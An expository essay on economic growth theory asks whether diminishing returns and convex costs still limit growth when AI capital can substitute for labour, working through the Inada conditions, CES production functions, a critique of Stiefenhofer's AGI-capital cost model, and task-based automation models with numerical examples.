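# Do diminishing returns and rising costs still hold when capital can do the work of people?

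## What the assumptions say and what they do in a growth model

A growth model is a small set of equations that links an economy's output to its workers and its capital (machines, buildings, vehicles and software) and tracks all three over time. Most growth models assume that an extra unit of capital always adds some output, that each unit adds less than the one before, and that costs rise faster and faster with scale. Under these assumptions, saving and building cannot sustain growth on their own, because eventually all new capital goes to replacing old capital. After that, only new technology raises output per worker.

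These assumptions date from a time when capital needed people to run it. AI capital (chips, data centres, software and robots that can do people's work) may not need them. Economists disagree about whether an economy that can build substitutes for workers could keep growing by accumulating capital alone, or would reach the same limit to growth somewhat later. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but some comes from treating logically separate assumptions as one, when one of them matters far more than the rest.

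### The production function and the Inada conditions

A production function gives the output an economy can make from its inputs. With output Y, capital K and labour L, it is written Y = F(K, L). The marginal product of capital, F_K, is the extra output from one more unit of capital with labour unchanged. Diminishing returns to capital means that F_K falls as K grows with L fixed.

Constant returns to scale means that doubling capital and labour together doubles output. This is compatible with diminishing returns, and most growth models have both properties. A second workshop with its own staff makes as much as the first, while a second set of tools for the same staff adds less than the first set did. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), the American economist Robert Solow started from constant returns and acknowledged that this amounts to assuming there is no fixed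 factor, meaning a scarce resource, like land, that nobody can make more of. Given constant returns, output per worker depends only on capital per worker, k = K/L, and is usually written f(k). The slope of f is F_K.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms raise capital per worker by about σ%. Inputs are gross substitutes when σ is above one and gross complements when it is below one. When markets are competitive and each input earns its marginal product, a 1% rise in capital per worker changes the ratio of capital income to labour income by (σ − 1)/σ percent, a relation that *A note on 2-input neoclassical production functions* (Moysan and Senouci, 2016) gives in general form. So capital's share of income grows with accumulation when σ is above one and shrinks when σ is below one.

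Under the Inada conditions, the marginal product of an input approaches infinity as the input approaches zero, and falls to zero as the input grows without limit. Hirofumi Uzawa had used conditions of this kind to ensure that his growth model had an equilibrium. Ken-Ichi Inada made them explicit in 1963, in comments on that model, which had one sector for consumption goods and another for investment goods. Maußner and Irmen (2017), in *A Note on the Characterization of the Neoclassical Production Function*, point out that Inada offered no economic argument for them and called them simply "derivative conditions". The main defence ever since has been that they make the mathematics easier. De la Fonteijne (2015), in *Do Inada Conditions imply Cobb-Douglas Asymptotic Behavior*, quotes the economist Frank Hahn, who in 1965 described the assumptions behind a unique equilibrium in such models as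 "all terrible assumptions".

### Four claims that are easy to run together

People who say that "capital has diminishing returns" may have any of four things in mind.

The weakest assumption is that output rises with capital, so that F_K is positive. Even this can fail, as in the fixed-proportions economy Solow works through, where each machine needs a set number of workers. Once every worker is assigned to a machine, another machine would stand idle, so its marginal product is zero.

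A stronger claim is that each added unit of capital raises output by less than the one before. This is diminishing returns in the strict sense, and it concerns only the direction in which F_K moves.

The Inada condition for large K is stronger still, because it requires F_K to approach zero as K grows. A function can have diminishing returns everywhere and still fail this condition. For example, the marginal product of f(k) = 0.1k + √k is 0.1 + 1/(2√k), which always falls as k rises but stays above 0.1.

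The remaining claim is that costs are convex, meaning that the cost of each added unit never falls as scale grows. In the cases that worry people, this added cost always rises, which makes costs strictly convex. Convexity follows from diminishing returns only under certain conditions.

Conversely, people can confuse a marginal product that tends to zero with a limit on output. With f(k) = √k, the marginal product tends to zero, but output has no upper limit. The Inada conditions require output to be unlimited. Under a stricter formal law of diminishing returns, which Ronald Shephard proposed in 1970, a fixed amount of an essential input limits output. In *Inada Conditions and the Law of Diminishing Returns*, Färe and Primont (2002) showed that Shephard's law and the Inada conditions are "fundamentally inconsistent", so "diminishing returns" in Shephard's sense describes a different economy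 from "diminishing returns" in Inada's.

### Why the limit of the marginal product matters most

Solow opened his paper by saying that all theory rests on assumptions that are not quite true, and that the ones to worry about are the "crucial" ones, on which the conclusions depend sensitively. He was criticizing the assumption of fixed proportions in earlier models by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, but his own model also has a crucial assumption.

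In the model, people save a constant fraction s of output and turn it into new capital, while a fraction δ of existing capital wears out each year. Let the labour force be constant and technology unchanging. Then capital changes each year by

sF(K, L) − δK,

and dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital:

growth rate = s(Y/K) − δ.

How fast capital grows depends on Y/K, the average output per unit of capital. Under diminishing returns, Y/K falls as capital accumulates, so growth slows. If it would eventually fall below δ/s, the depreciation rate divided by the saving rate, there is a steady state, a level of capital at which additions exactly match losses. Otherwise, capital grows forever.

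Now Y/K and F_K have the same limit as capital grows. The average lies above the marginal product throughout, but if F_K settles towards some floor m, the early, more productive units of capital become a negligible part of the whole and the average settles towards m as well. So capital grows forever without new technology if

s × (the limit of F_K) > δ,

and its growth rate tends to sm − δ. When the limit of F_K is zero, as Inada assumed, no saving rate can satisfy this. The Inada conditions therefore guarantee that the economy has a single positive steady state and moves towards it from any starting point, as Greiner, in *Inada Conditions*, explains for the version with a growing labour force. In that version the worn-out fraction δ gives way to n + δ, where n is the growth rate of labour, because new workers need equipping as well.

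Solow saw the other possibility, and one of his diagrams shows it. The curve has "diminishing marginal productivity throughout" but lies above the line of required investment at every point. That economy is so productive and saves so much that capital per worker grows "beyond all limits". Solow measured output after depreciation, so n alone takes the place of δ in his equations. His suggested formula for the curve, in which saving per worker equals nk + √k, is a borderline case, since s times the floor on F_K equals n exactly. Capital per worker still grows without end, but only roughly with the square of time, so its growth rate falls toward zero. Growth at a steady percentage rate requires a floor strictly above the threshold. Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli built a full theory of long-run growth on such a floor in *A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth* (1990).

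The floor on F_K is F(1, 0), the output of one unit of capital with no workers. Most of the argument comes from Maußner and Irmen. An input is essential if output is zero without it. If labour is essential, removing almost all the workers from a fixed stock of capital drives output towards zero, and output per unit of capital, Y/K, falls with it. Under constant returns, Y/K depends only on the ratio of capital to workers, so adding capital to a fixed number of workers has the same effect. Y/K therefore goes to zero as capital accumulates, and so does F_K, which is smaller than Y/K. If output is positive without labour, the same reasoning gives a positive floor. The growth condition means that the saved part of what machines produce without workers must be enough to more than replace the machines.

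This is why AI bears on the question. For a loom or a lorry of the 1950s, F(1, 0) was zero for practical purposes. It is positive in an economy where machines can do all work, and in the simplest version, called an AK economy, output is proportional to capital. But labour may not be the only essential input. Maußner and Irmen prove that when there are three or more inputs and any one of them is essential, the marginal product of each other input falls to zero as that other input grows alone. F_K would therefore still fall to zero in an economy that could do without workers but not without land.

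The assumption about the saving rate may not hold either. Solow considered what happens if people save less when capital yields less, and noted that saving could stop altogether at a low enough return. Jones and Manuelli's *Finite lifetimes and growth* (1992) studies economies of overlapping generations, where the young buy the capital stock from the old out of their own income. With one sector and a convex technology, long-run growth in these economies must be zero even if F_K has a floor, because the young do not earn enough to buy a large capital stock. The paper finds that redistribution to the young can restore growth.

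### The limits for the CES function

The CES function, whose elasticity of substitution is the same at every input mix, makes all this concrete:

Y = A[aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here A is the level of technology and a, between zero and one, is the weight on capital. At σ = 1 the formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas function Y = AK^a L^(1−a), the workhorse of applied economics. Differentiating the general form gives

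F_K = Aa[a + (1 − a)(L/K)^ρ]^((1−ρ)/ρ),

and the limits follow from what happens to (L/K)^ρ.

| σ | F_K as K goes to zero | F_K as K grows without limit | Output as K grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | Aa^(1/ρ), finite | 0 | levels off at A(1 − a)^(1/ρ)L |
| equal to 1 | infinite | 0 | unlimited |
| above 1 | infinite | Aa^(1/ρ), positive | unlimited |

Only the Cobb-Douglas case meets every Inada condition. With σ above one, F_K stays above a positive constant however large K becomes. With σ below one, F_K falls to zero as K grows, so growth by accumulation stops, as it does under the Inada conditions. But F_K stays finite as K approaches zero, which violates the condition for small K. If s times that finite limit is less than δ, capital cannot build up and shrinks toward zero. Solow also drew this case, as an economy too unproductive to maintain its capital per worker.

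A value of σ above one does not guarantee endless growth. For example, let A = 1, σ = 2, s = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, with labour fixed at one unit. Then ρ is one half, the exponent 1/ρ is 2, and the floor on F_K is a². Endless growth without new technology requires that floor to be above δ/s = 0.2.

With a = 0.4, the floor is 0.16. A quarter of that is 0.04, which is less than the 0.05 lost to wear, so growth stops. With a = 0.5, the floor is 0.25. A quarter of that is 0.0625, which is 0.0125 more than is lost to wear, so growth tends to 1.25% a year.

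Both economies start with one unit of capital, produce one unit of output and expand their capital at 20% a year. The first stops growing when capital reaches about 161 units and output about 32. At that level of capital, the second is still growing at about 2.3% a year. It never stops growing, but its growth rate falls toward 1.25% a year, at which capital doubles about every 55 years.

Solow's third illustration is the same example without the numbers. It uses a CES function with σ = 2 and has no steady state when sa² > n. Replacing n with δ in his formula for labour's share of income, 1 − a√(s/n), gives about 11% for the economy that stalls. So most income can go to capital even in an economy that has stopped accumulating it, and a falling labour share does not prove that growth has escaped diminishing returns.

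The stalled economy would grow without limit if its saving rate were above 31.25%, if A had a one-off rise of more than a quarter, or if σ rose past about 2.3. But at σ = 1.25 the floor would be 0.4 to the fifth power, about 0.01, and the economy would stall even if people saved everything they earned. Comparisons across values of σ depend on the units in which capital and labour are measured, and these hold for economies that produce the same output when K = L. Anyone who argues from σ to unlimited growth therefore also needs estimates of a, A, s and δ.

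### Convex cost as diminishing returns seen from the other side

Suppose labour is fixed at one unit and output is y = K^α, with α between zero and one. To produce y, a firm needs K = y^(1/α) units of capital. If each unit rents for p a year, capital costs py^(1/α) a year. With α = 1/3, doubling output multiplies that cost by eight. More generally, when capital is the only input that can change, one more unit of output costs p/F_K, where F_K is the marginal product of capital, so marginal cost rises exactly when F_K falls.

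Unit cost rises with output here because labour is fixed. If a firm has constant returns and can hire more of every input at unchanged prices, it can double output by doubling all its inputs, which doubles total cost, so cost is linear. Rising unit costs within each firm don't necessarily mean rising unit costs for the economy. Solow notes in a footnote that even if every firm's unit cost rises beyond some best size, an industry can expand at constant unit cost by adding more firms of that size. For cost to be strictly convex across the whole economy, something must make unit cost rise even when firms can be copied, such as a fixed factor or an input whose price rises as demand for it grows.

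Even strict convexity does not determine whether growth stops. In the earlier economy with a = 0.5, the marginal product falls towards 0.25, so marginal cost, p/F_K, rises forever but never exceeds 4p. The cost curve is strictly convex, yet almost straight once the economy is large enough. F_K falls to zero only if marginal cost rises without limit.

Convexity can also enter the growth equation through upkeep, separately from the cost of output. Solow's depreciation term, δK, is proportional to the capital stock, but if the running costs of AI capital rose faster than the stock, they could overtake saving even in an economy with a high floor on F_K. An adjustment cost, the cost of adding capital quickly, differs from both because it depends on the speed of building rather than the size of the existing stock.

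### When the elasticity is not constant

σ need not be the same at every level of capital. For the general case, Palivos and Karagiannis (2010), in *The Elasticity of Substitution as an Engine of Growth*, proved that F_K has a positive floor if σ stays above one as capital grows without bound. This condition is sufficient for a positive floor but not necessary, and growth continues only if the floor is high enough.

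The Inada condition for large K requires only that F_K tend to zero in the limit, so F_K can fall very slowly. Moysan and Senouci construct a function, k/(λ + ln k)^λ up to a constant, whose σ exceeds one at every large k but falls towards one. Capital's share of income tends to 100%, yet F_K still tends to zero. With λ = 1 and the constant set to one, F_K is about 0.21 when capital per worker is 10 and about 0.06 when it is a million. In a Cobb-Douglas economy with α = 1/3, a thousandfold rise in capital per worker cuts F_K by a factor of 100. Both economies satisfy the condition, but they behave very differently over any period a planner might care about.

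Economists have argued for two decades over how much the Inada conditions restrict a production function. The answer matters for AI because it shows how much adopting the conditions already assumes about machines and workers. Barelli and Pessôa (2003), in *Inada conditions imply that production function must be asymptotically Cobb-Douglas*, showed that any smooth, strictly concave function fits between two CES functions on each open interval. For very large k, a CES function with σ above one keeps F_K above a positive floor, and one with σ below one has a ceiling on output. The Inada conditions rule out both. This seems to leave only σ = 1, so they concluded that the function must come to behave like Cobb-Douglas.

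In *Do Inada conditions imply that production function must be asymptotically Cobb-Douglas?*, Litina and Palivos (2008) corrected a mistake in an intermediate step of the earlier paper and upheld its result that σ tends to one. They objected to the earlier paper's use of "asymptotically Cobb-Douglas" for all functions with this property, because those functions are a wider class than Cobb-Douglas.

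De la Fonteijne tried to restore the original claim. He argued that k, f and f′ each move in one direction only, so capital's share, kf′/f, must eventually do so too and settle strictly between zero and one. This doesn't follow, and Moysan and Senouci give counterexamples. In the logarithmic function above, capital's share goes to one. They also show that the share can fluctuate forever without violating the Inada conditions. In another of their functions, the share settles down but σ keeps swinging between 2/3 and 2, so σ need not tend to one. The weaker claim that still holds is that if σ has a limit, that limit is one.

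Chilarescu (2026), in *Some properties of a production function*, still repeats the claim, citing a 2021 proof by Ata Ozkaya to which the same counterexamples apply. The paper's own function, f(k) = Ak^θ(αk^ψ + β)^ω, is more useful because, for suitable parameters, it meets every Inada condition while σ varies. With the values in the paper's first simulation, the formula for σ gives a peak of about 2 when capital per worker is near 15, after which σ drifts back towards one. Near that peak, machines replace workers as readily as in the worked example with endless growth, yet in this economy F_K falls to zero and growth from accumulation alone eventually stops. The growth condition depends on how production behaves at levels of capital per worker that no economy has reached, so an estimate of σ from past data cannot show whether it holds without a further assumption about how σ changes as capital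 per worker rises.

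## The view that rising costs put a ceiling on AI capital

Even where machines can do all the work of people, rising upkeep costs could stop capital from growing. The economist Pascal Stiefenhofer models this possibility in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Social Contract* (2025). His "AGI capital" (for artificial general intelligence) is AI capital that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person can. The paper's main conclusion is that steeply rising costs would stop AI capital at a finite level and so protect wages, while slowly rising costs would let it grow without limit and drive wages to zero. The first half is right if costs rise steeply enough, but convexity, meaning that each added unit costs more than the last, does not guarantee that they do. The second half is wrong about wages, which would rise rather than fall.

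### How the model works

Output comes from a CES function of capital and human labour. Ordinary capital, K₀, stays fixed while AI capital, K, accumulates. The two are perfect substitutes, so only their sum matters:

Y = A[a(K₀ + K)^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

More AI capital therefore always means more output. The stock of AI capital changes each year by

φsY + (θ − δ)K − C − V(K).

The first term is investment. A share s of output goes to AI research and development, and each unit spent creates φ units of AI capital. The stock also improves itself at rate θ and wears out at rate δ. C is the fixed cost of infrastructure, regulation and organisational overhead, and V(K) is a variable cost that depends on the amount of AI capital.

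Self-improvement adds capital without using any output. If θ is larger than δ and there are no running costs, AI capital grows at the rate θ − δ even when nobody invests in it. Diminishing returns cannot stop that growth, however strong they are, because it does not depend on production. It stops only if something else is subtracted, which in Stiefenhofer's model is the running costs, V(K).

V(K) is a running cost, and if it rises fast enough, it can limit the eventual size of the capital stock. Adjustment costs, the costs of installing capital, affect how fast the stock grows. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), for example, deals with adjustment costs. When these are strictly convex and suppliers charge more as demand rises, each extra dollar buys less capacity, so capacity can grow at most in proportion to capital. A cap on borrowing and a positive cost of finance then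 keep capital itself from growing faster than exponentially, but these conditions don't limit its eventual size.

Stiefenhofer assumes that V is positive, increasing and convex, and sorts costs by how they grow as K becomes large. A cost is superlinear if it eventually exceeds some fixed multiple of K^(1+ε), for some ε above zero. It is linear if V/K settles at a positive number, and sublinear if V/K tends to zero.

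In the paper, AI capital under superlinear costs approaches a single finite level from any starting point. Under sublinear costs, it grows forever as long as demand holds up. Fixed costs create a minimum viable scale, below which AI capital shrinks. If two economies differ only in V, the one whose costs curve more has the lower ceiling. Stiefenhofer concludes that superlinear cost is "necessary and sufficient" for people to keep their economic role without redistribution, and suggests that societies could create such costs deliberately, such as by taxing scale or choosing designs that are harder to coordinate.

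### The reasons for expecting convex costs

Stiefenhofer argues that V is positive because AI capital needs energy, computation and supervision at every scale, increasing because larger systems need more coordination, maintenance and day-to-day operation, and convex because large systems become fragile and congested, so that each expansion causes disproportionate difficulty. Stiefenhofer describes this as "broadly consistent with empirical patterns" in cloud computing, other high-tech infrastructure and complex organisations, but cites no study of them and presents no data.

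Only the last reason supports convexity. Energy costs rise linearly unless electricity becomes more expensive, and an operator can avoid congestion within a data centre by building a second one. As with firms that can be copied, costs are superlinear across a whole economy only if the sites compete for something scarce or must work together in a way that gets harder as their number grows. Both are possible, but measured costs of chips and power are better evidence for or against them than the general observation that big systems are complicated.

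Stiefenhofer took nearly the opposite view in an earlier 2025 paper, *The Future of Work and Capital*, in which AI labour has near-zero marginal cost and self-improving AI capital may yield "super-linear returns". The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since software can be cheap to copy while the hardware that runs it is expensive to scale. But Stiefenhofer does not explain the change of emphasis in the later paper, and whether the model puts a ceiling on AI capital depends largely on which position it uses.

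### Why convexity alone does not give a ceiling

The assumptions that V is increasing and convex rule out the unlimited growth that Stiefenhofer warns about, because that growth requires a sublinear cost. The slope of an increasing convex function is positive and never falls. If the thousandth unit of AI capital adds 0.05 to yearly costs, every later unit adds at least 0.05, so V/K cannot tend to zero, as it would with a sublinear cost. Stiefenhofer calls convexity "optional" in the theorem that contrasts the two cases, which removes the contradiction there. But the reasons for convexity must then fail in the very economy where AI capital grows without limit.

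Linear costs are a more serious difficulty, because they are convex in the weak sense that Stiefenhofer uses. In one theorem, Stiefenhofer claims that every convex V produces a unique finite steady state because V must eventually overtake (θ − δ)K, but a linear V need not do so. Suppose θ − δ is 0.10 a year and net investment, φsY − C, is constant. A steady state is then a level of K at which net investment plus 0.10K equals V(K).

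| Net investment per year | V(K) | Steady states | What happens to AI capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001K² | about 131 | settles at 131 |
| 4 | 0.15K | 80 | settles at 80 |
| 4 | 0.05K | none | grows forever, at a rate tending to 5% |
| −2 | 0.001K² | about 28 and 72 | dies out from below 28, settles at 72 from above it |
| −2 | 0.002K² | none | dies out from any starting point |

In the third row, each unit of AI capital adds 0.10 through self-improvement, after subtracting wear, and costs 0.05 to run. In the model, this gain always exceeds the running cost.

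Strict convexity does not guarantee a ceiling either. With V = 0.05K²/(K + 10), the cost of running one more unit keeps rising but never reaches 0.05, so AI capital again grows without end. A ceiling also does not require superlinear cost in Stiefenhofer's sense. The linear cost 0.15K produces one in the second row, and 0.01K ln(1 + K) would too. This second cost eventually exceeds every multiple of K but grows more slowly than K^(1+ε) for any ε > 0, so it belongs to none of the three classes.

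The theorem about curvature fails for a related reason. The first cost in the table is more curved than the second, which is a straight line, yet the first cost's ceiling is higher, at 131 against 80. The proof relies on the more curved cost eventually becoming the larger one, but that happens only beyond 150 units, and both economies stop growing before then. The height of a ceiling depends on how large costs are near it, which can't be inferred from curvature far beyond it. The theorem also requires output to rise with K, but letting net investment rise slightly with K moves both ceilings a little and leaves their order unchanged.

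### Where the theorems rely on bounded output

Stiefenhofer's ceiling theorems need something close to constant investment, since they assume that output has an upper limit or settles at a fixed level. But the model's production function has no upper limit when ρ is positive, meaning that AI capital and workers are gross substitutes. Output then eventually grows in proportion to AI capital, which is what Stiefenhofer assumes in the theorem on unlimited growth. Some of the contrast between the ceiling and unlimited growth therefore comes from different assumptions about output, not costs.

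In the earlier example of an economy that never stops growing, σ is 2, a is 0.5, and output per unit of capital tends to 0.25. If a quarter of output becomes AI capital, investment tends to 0.0625K. If V is 0.15K, running costs exceed net self-improvement by 0.05K. This is less than investment, so AI capital grows forever at a rate tending to 1.25% a year. The ceiling of 80 existed only because investment stayed at 4 while the economy grew.

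With a quadratic cost of V = 0.001K², however, the same economy still has a ceiling, at about 172 units if fixed costs and ordinary capital are negligible. Under constant returns and diminishing returns to capital, output can grow at most in proportion to capital once capital is large, so a cost that rises with the square of capital must eventually exceed it. This part of Stiefenhofer's argument therefore holds without assuming that output is bounded.

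The general condition extends Solow's. Once AI capital is large enough, it keeps growing without limit if

φs × (limit of Y/K) + θ > δ + (limit of V/K).

The left side is what each unit of AI capital adds in the long run through investment and self-improvement, and the right side is what it loses to wear and running costs. If V/K, the average running cost of AI capital, rises without limit, no saving rate or degree of substitutability can satisfy the condition. If V/K levels off, the outcome depends on the parameter values. So the ceiling depends on the claim that V/K rises without limit, which is much stronger than the claim that running costs are convex.

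A limit on output is not enough to produce a ceiling either. Stiefenhofer argues that it would keep AI capital finite in the version of the model without running costs, and gives the steady state as −φsY/(θ − δ). But this value is negative when θ is above δ, so AI capital would keep improving itself, as the paper's first result implies.

*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models a similar relationship between growth and cost, but for knowledge instead of AI capital. The costs of generating and checking ideas rise with the stock of knowledge. If they rise faster than new ideas arrive, knowledge reaches a steady state. If they rise more slowly, growth accelerates until the stock becomes infinite at a finite date. The result again depends largely on the exponents the modeller chooses, because they determine which term grows faster in the long run.

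### Minimum viable scale

Fixed costs can stop AI capital from getting started. When they exceed the investment that research spending brings in, a small stock cannot make up the difference, so net investment is negative. In the fourth row of the table, AI capital shrinks to nothing if it is below the minimum viable scale of about 28 units, and grows towards 72 if it is above it. Stiefenhofer notes that an outside subsidy could sustain a smaller stock.

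This threshold is itself a steady state, since AI capital that starts at exactly 28 stays there. That contradicts the theorem that AI capital approaches the same steady state from every starting point. The proof assumes that costs always rise faster than self-improvement as AI capital grows. But at 28 units, one more unit adds about 0.055 to costs and 0.10 through self-improvement, so an increase above 28 leads to further growth. Rising costs bring AI capital back to the steady state only at 72, where one more unit adds about 0.145 to costs.

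Stiefenhofer's minimum viable scale also depends on assuming that output is zero without AI capital. This does not fit the model's production function, in which people and ordinary capital produce something on their own. If the research share of that output covers the fixed cost, AI capital can grow from nothing and there is no threshold. If costs are high enough, as in the last row of the table, no scale is viable.

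Where a threshold exists, a temporary rise in fixed costs can have lasting effects. Fixed costs in the model can jump every five periods, and Stiefenhofer treats these jumps as temporary setbacks that don't affect the long run. But suppose the economy is resting at 72 units of AI capital and its fixed cost rises from 2 units a year to 3. Self-improvement net of variable cost peaks at 2.5 units a year, when the stock is 50 units, so it can't cover the new fixed cost and AI capital shrinks. If the fixed cost returns to 2 only after the stock has fallen below 28 units, the stock keeps shrinking.

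A minimum viable scale has the opposite effect to diminishing returns. In this example, the growth rate of AI capital rises with the stock until the stock reaches about 45 units, then falls. An economy can therefore have increasing returns over one range and still have a firm ceiling at a higher level.

Economists have studied such thresholds rigorously, though for other kinds of capital. In *Critical capital stock in a continuous time growth model*, Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura (2019) consider a society that chooses how much to consume and invest to maximize its discounted well-being over all future time. Its production function has increasing returns at small scale and diminishing returns at larger scale. They give infrastructure in developing countries and populations of living resources as plausible examples. If the society starts below the critical capital stock, its best plan is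 to run capital down to zero, while if it starts above that level, its best plan leads to a high steady state.

Akao and colleagues prove that exactly one such threshold exists if the discount rate, which measures impatience, is above the marginal product of capital at zero capital, and the high steady state is worth staying in once society has reached it. The threshold starts at zero and rises continuously with the discount rate until it meets the high steady state. At any higher discount rate, the best plan is to use up the capital, however much there is. This cut-off rate lies between the highest average product and the highest marginal product of capital, which are about 12.6% and 16.3% in their numerical example.

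The cut-off's position in that range depends on how willing people are to move consumption between dates. In the version published in 2025, *Critical capital stock in a continuous-time growth model*, the cut-off approaches the lower end as that willingness grows without limit, and the upper end as it falls to zero.

In Stiefenhofer's model a fixed share of output goes to research, so the threshold is a technical number. When people choose how much to invest, the threshold also depends on their patience, and one society may build up a stock of capital that a less patient one would let run down. The 2019 results assume that the marginal product of capital falls to zero, but they also hold if it falls only to a positive floor below the discount rate. A threshold at small scale therefore does not determine what happens at large scale.

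### What more capital does to wages

Stiefenhofer welcomes a ceiling because, in the paper, unlimited AI capital drives the wage to zero whenever capital and labour are substitutes. But in a constant-returns production function with two inputs, diminishing returns to capital imply that more capital raises the wage.

Under constant returns, the marginal product of capital depends only on the ratio of capital to labour, so doubling both leaves F_K unchanged. The effect on F_K of adding 1% to capital must therefore cancel the effect of adding 1% to labour:

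K × F_KK + L × F_KL = 0.

F_KK is the change in the marginal product of capital when capital rises by a unit, and F_KL is the change when labour does. F_KL also equals F_LK, the change in the marginal product of labour when capital rises by a unit. Rearranging gives

F_LK = −(K/L)F_KK.

Diminishing returns mean that F_KK is negative, so F_LK is positive. In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour, so more capital raises the wage as it lowers the return on capital. If returns to capital are constant, F_KK is zero and more capital leaves the wage unchanged. The wage falls only if returns to capital increase.

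The last step of the published proof is wrong. Stiefenhofer correctly finds that for large K the wage is proportional to K^(1−ρ), and then notes that this tends to zero if ρ is above one. But gross substitutes have ρ between zero and one, as Stiefenhofer assumes in several other theorems, so K^(1−ρ) grows without limit. A value of ρ above one would make σ negative and mean that each unit of capital adds more than the last. *The Future of Work and Capital* has the same mistake in a version with four inputs.

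Labour's share of income does fall towards zero, which is easy to confuse with a fall in wages. In the economy with σ = 2, a = 0.5 and one unit of labour, raising total capital from 1 to 100 raises output from 1 to about 30 and the wage from 0.5 to 2.75, while labour's share drops from 50% to about 9%. At 10,000 units of capital, the wage is about 25 and labour's share is 1%. Stiefenhofer defines "human economic power" as labour's share, so that part of the paper's worry still holds. The worry that wages will collapse does not, and neither does the argument that demand would collapse because wages fall to zero.

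This reverses the advice, because in Stiefenhofer's model a tax on scale or a deliberately awkward design would lower the ceiling on AI capital and so lower the wage. Labour would get a larger share of a smaller total. People who care about workers' relative position might still want that, even though wages would be lower.

The identity has limits of its own. It covers two inputs and an unchanging technology, and AI may bring more than one kind of capital or change the production function itself. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), for instance, treats AI capital and physical capital as separate stocks. Suppose that output is

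Y = K₀^α[aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ),

so that workers and AI capital compete for the use of a fixed amount of physical capital, K₀. More AI capital then raises the wage only if ρ is below 1 − α. With α at one third, that means σ below 3. If AI replaces workers more easily than that, each addition to AI capital lowers the wage, even though returns to AI capital diminish.

New technology can also lower wages directly. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) starts from the fact that, under constant returns, the wage is labour's share of income times output per worker. A technology that reduces labour's share therefore lowers the wage unless it raises output per worker enough to offset this. A fall in wages after a wave of automation would therefore not contradict the identity, which concerns adding capital while technology stays the same.

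### Costs that rise with scale but fall over time

In Stiefenhofer's model, V depends only on the amount of AI capital, so a given stock costs the same to run in any year. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) instead assumes that the cost of replacing one unit of labour falls exponentially as AI becomes more capable, and that capability itself grows exponentially. At any given level of capability in Song's model, replacing twice as many tasks costs twice as much.

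In Song's numerical illustration, the cost of replacing a unit of labour starts at about 4.4 times the wage, equals the wage in period 31 and falls to about a fifth of it by period 40. Adoption lags behind what the technology can do. AI has taken over 16% of tasks by period 31, 88% by period 40 and 99% by period 49.

Song's economy still runs into a limit, since the profit rate falls from 0.86 to about 0.05 by period 49 and then tends to zero. This happens because Song assumes, following one strand of political economy, that only living labour creates new value and machines merely pass on the value already in them. Once people do almost none of the work, there is almost no new value to provide a profit. If tasks done by AI counted for as much as tasks done by people, and the number of tasks stayed at its starting level, the same figures would give a profit rate that rises towards 5.5. Song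 states the assumption openly, but it concerns how to count value, not how many goods the economy can make, so it gives no reason to expect F_K to fall.

Song's cost assumption is more useful than the conclusion about profit, because it is compatible with Stiefenhofer's. A larger stock of AI capital might cost more per unit to run in any one year, while the cost of running a stock of a given size falls over time. Suppose V = cK², with net investment of 4 and θ − δ at 0.10 as before. Halving c from 0.001 to 0.0005 raises the ceiling from 131 to 234. If c keeps falling at a steady rate, AI capital grows in the long run about as fast as c falls, up to a maximum of 10% a year. Superlinear cost holds AI capital at a fixed level only if technology eventually stops making AI cheaper to run.

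## The view that work only people can do keeps returns diminishing

Even if AI capital stayed cheap to build and run at any scale, returns to it could still diminish because some work needs people. Economists who hold this view divide production into tasks. Machines take over more and more tasks, but output depends on all of them, so the tasks that people still do limit what extra machines can add. The argument holds even if AI is very capable, as long as tasks are gross complements and machines never take over all of them.

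### The task model

The standard version comes from Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Output is a CES combination of a fixed range of tasks, and σ now measures how easily one task replaces another. Capital does a share b of the tasks and people do the rest. If capital and labour each spread evenly over their own tasks, every automated task gets K/b units of capital and every human task gets L/(1 − b) units of labour. With the level of technology set to one, output is

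Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ).

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and this becomes

Y = 1/[b²/K + (1 − b)²/L].

As capital grows without limit, the first term in the bracket goes to zero and output approaches a ceiling of L/(1 − b)². The ceiling is 4L when machines can do half the tasks, 100L when they can do 90% and 10,000L when they can do 99%. The marginal product of capital, (bY/K)², falls to zero in all three cases because labour is still an essential input.

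The ceiling depends heavily on σ. Its general formula is L/(1 − b)^(1/(1 − σ)), so at σ = 0.3 the three ceilings drop to about 2.7L, 27L and 720L. They rise without limit as σ approaches one. At σ = 1, the model becomes an earlier one by the economist Joseph Zeira, which is Cobb-Douglas with exponent b on capital and so has no ceiling. With b at 0.99 in Zeira's model, a thousandfold rise in capital per worker cuts F_K by only 7%. But his model implies that automation should have raised both growth and capital's share of income. Both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, which is partly why Aghion and colleagues set σ below one.

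### How far away the ceiling is

The formula for output applies only once capital is plentiful. Aghion and colleagues note that automating a task raises output only if each automated task gets more capital than each human task gets labour, which requires K/L to be above b/(1 − b).

Suppose capital is scarcer than that, and one unit of capital does as much as one worker in the tasks machines can do. People will then do some of those tasks too. The economy can spread capital and labour evenly over all tasks, and output is K + L. Each extra unit of capital adds one unit of output, so returns do not diminish until K reaches bL/(1 − b).

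The table shows the results for one unit of labour, with the 25% saving rate and 5% depreciation rate from the earlier examples. Each economy starts with one unit of capital, and b stays constant.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output ceiling | Capital at which returns start to diminish | Output when capital stops growing | Years of output growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 3.8 | about 2 |
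| 90% | 100 | 9 | about 84 | about 16 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 99 | about 8,000 | about 39 |

No amount of saving can raise output above the ceiling, but the ceiling can be so high that it hardly matters for decades. In the 99% economy, output rises more than a thousandfold before its growth rate drops below 10%.

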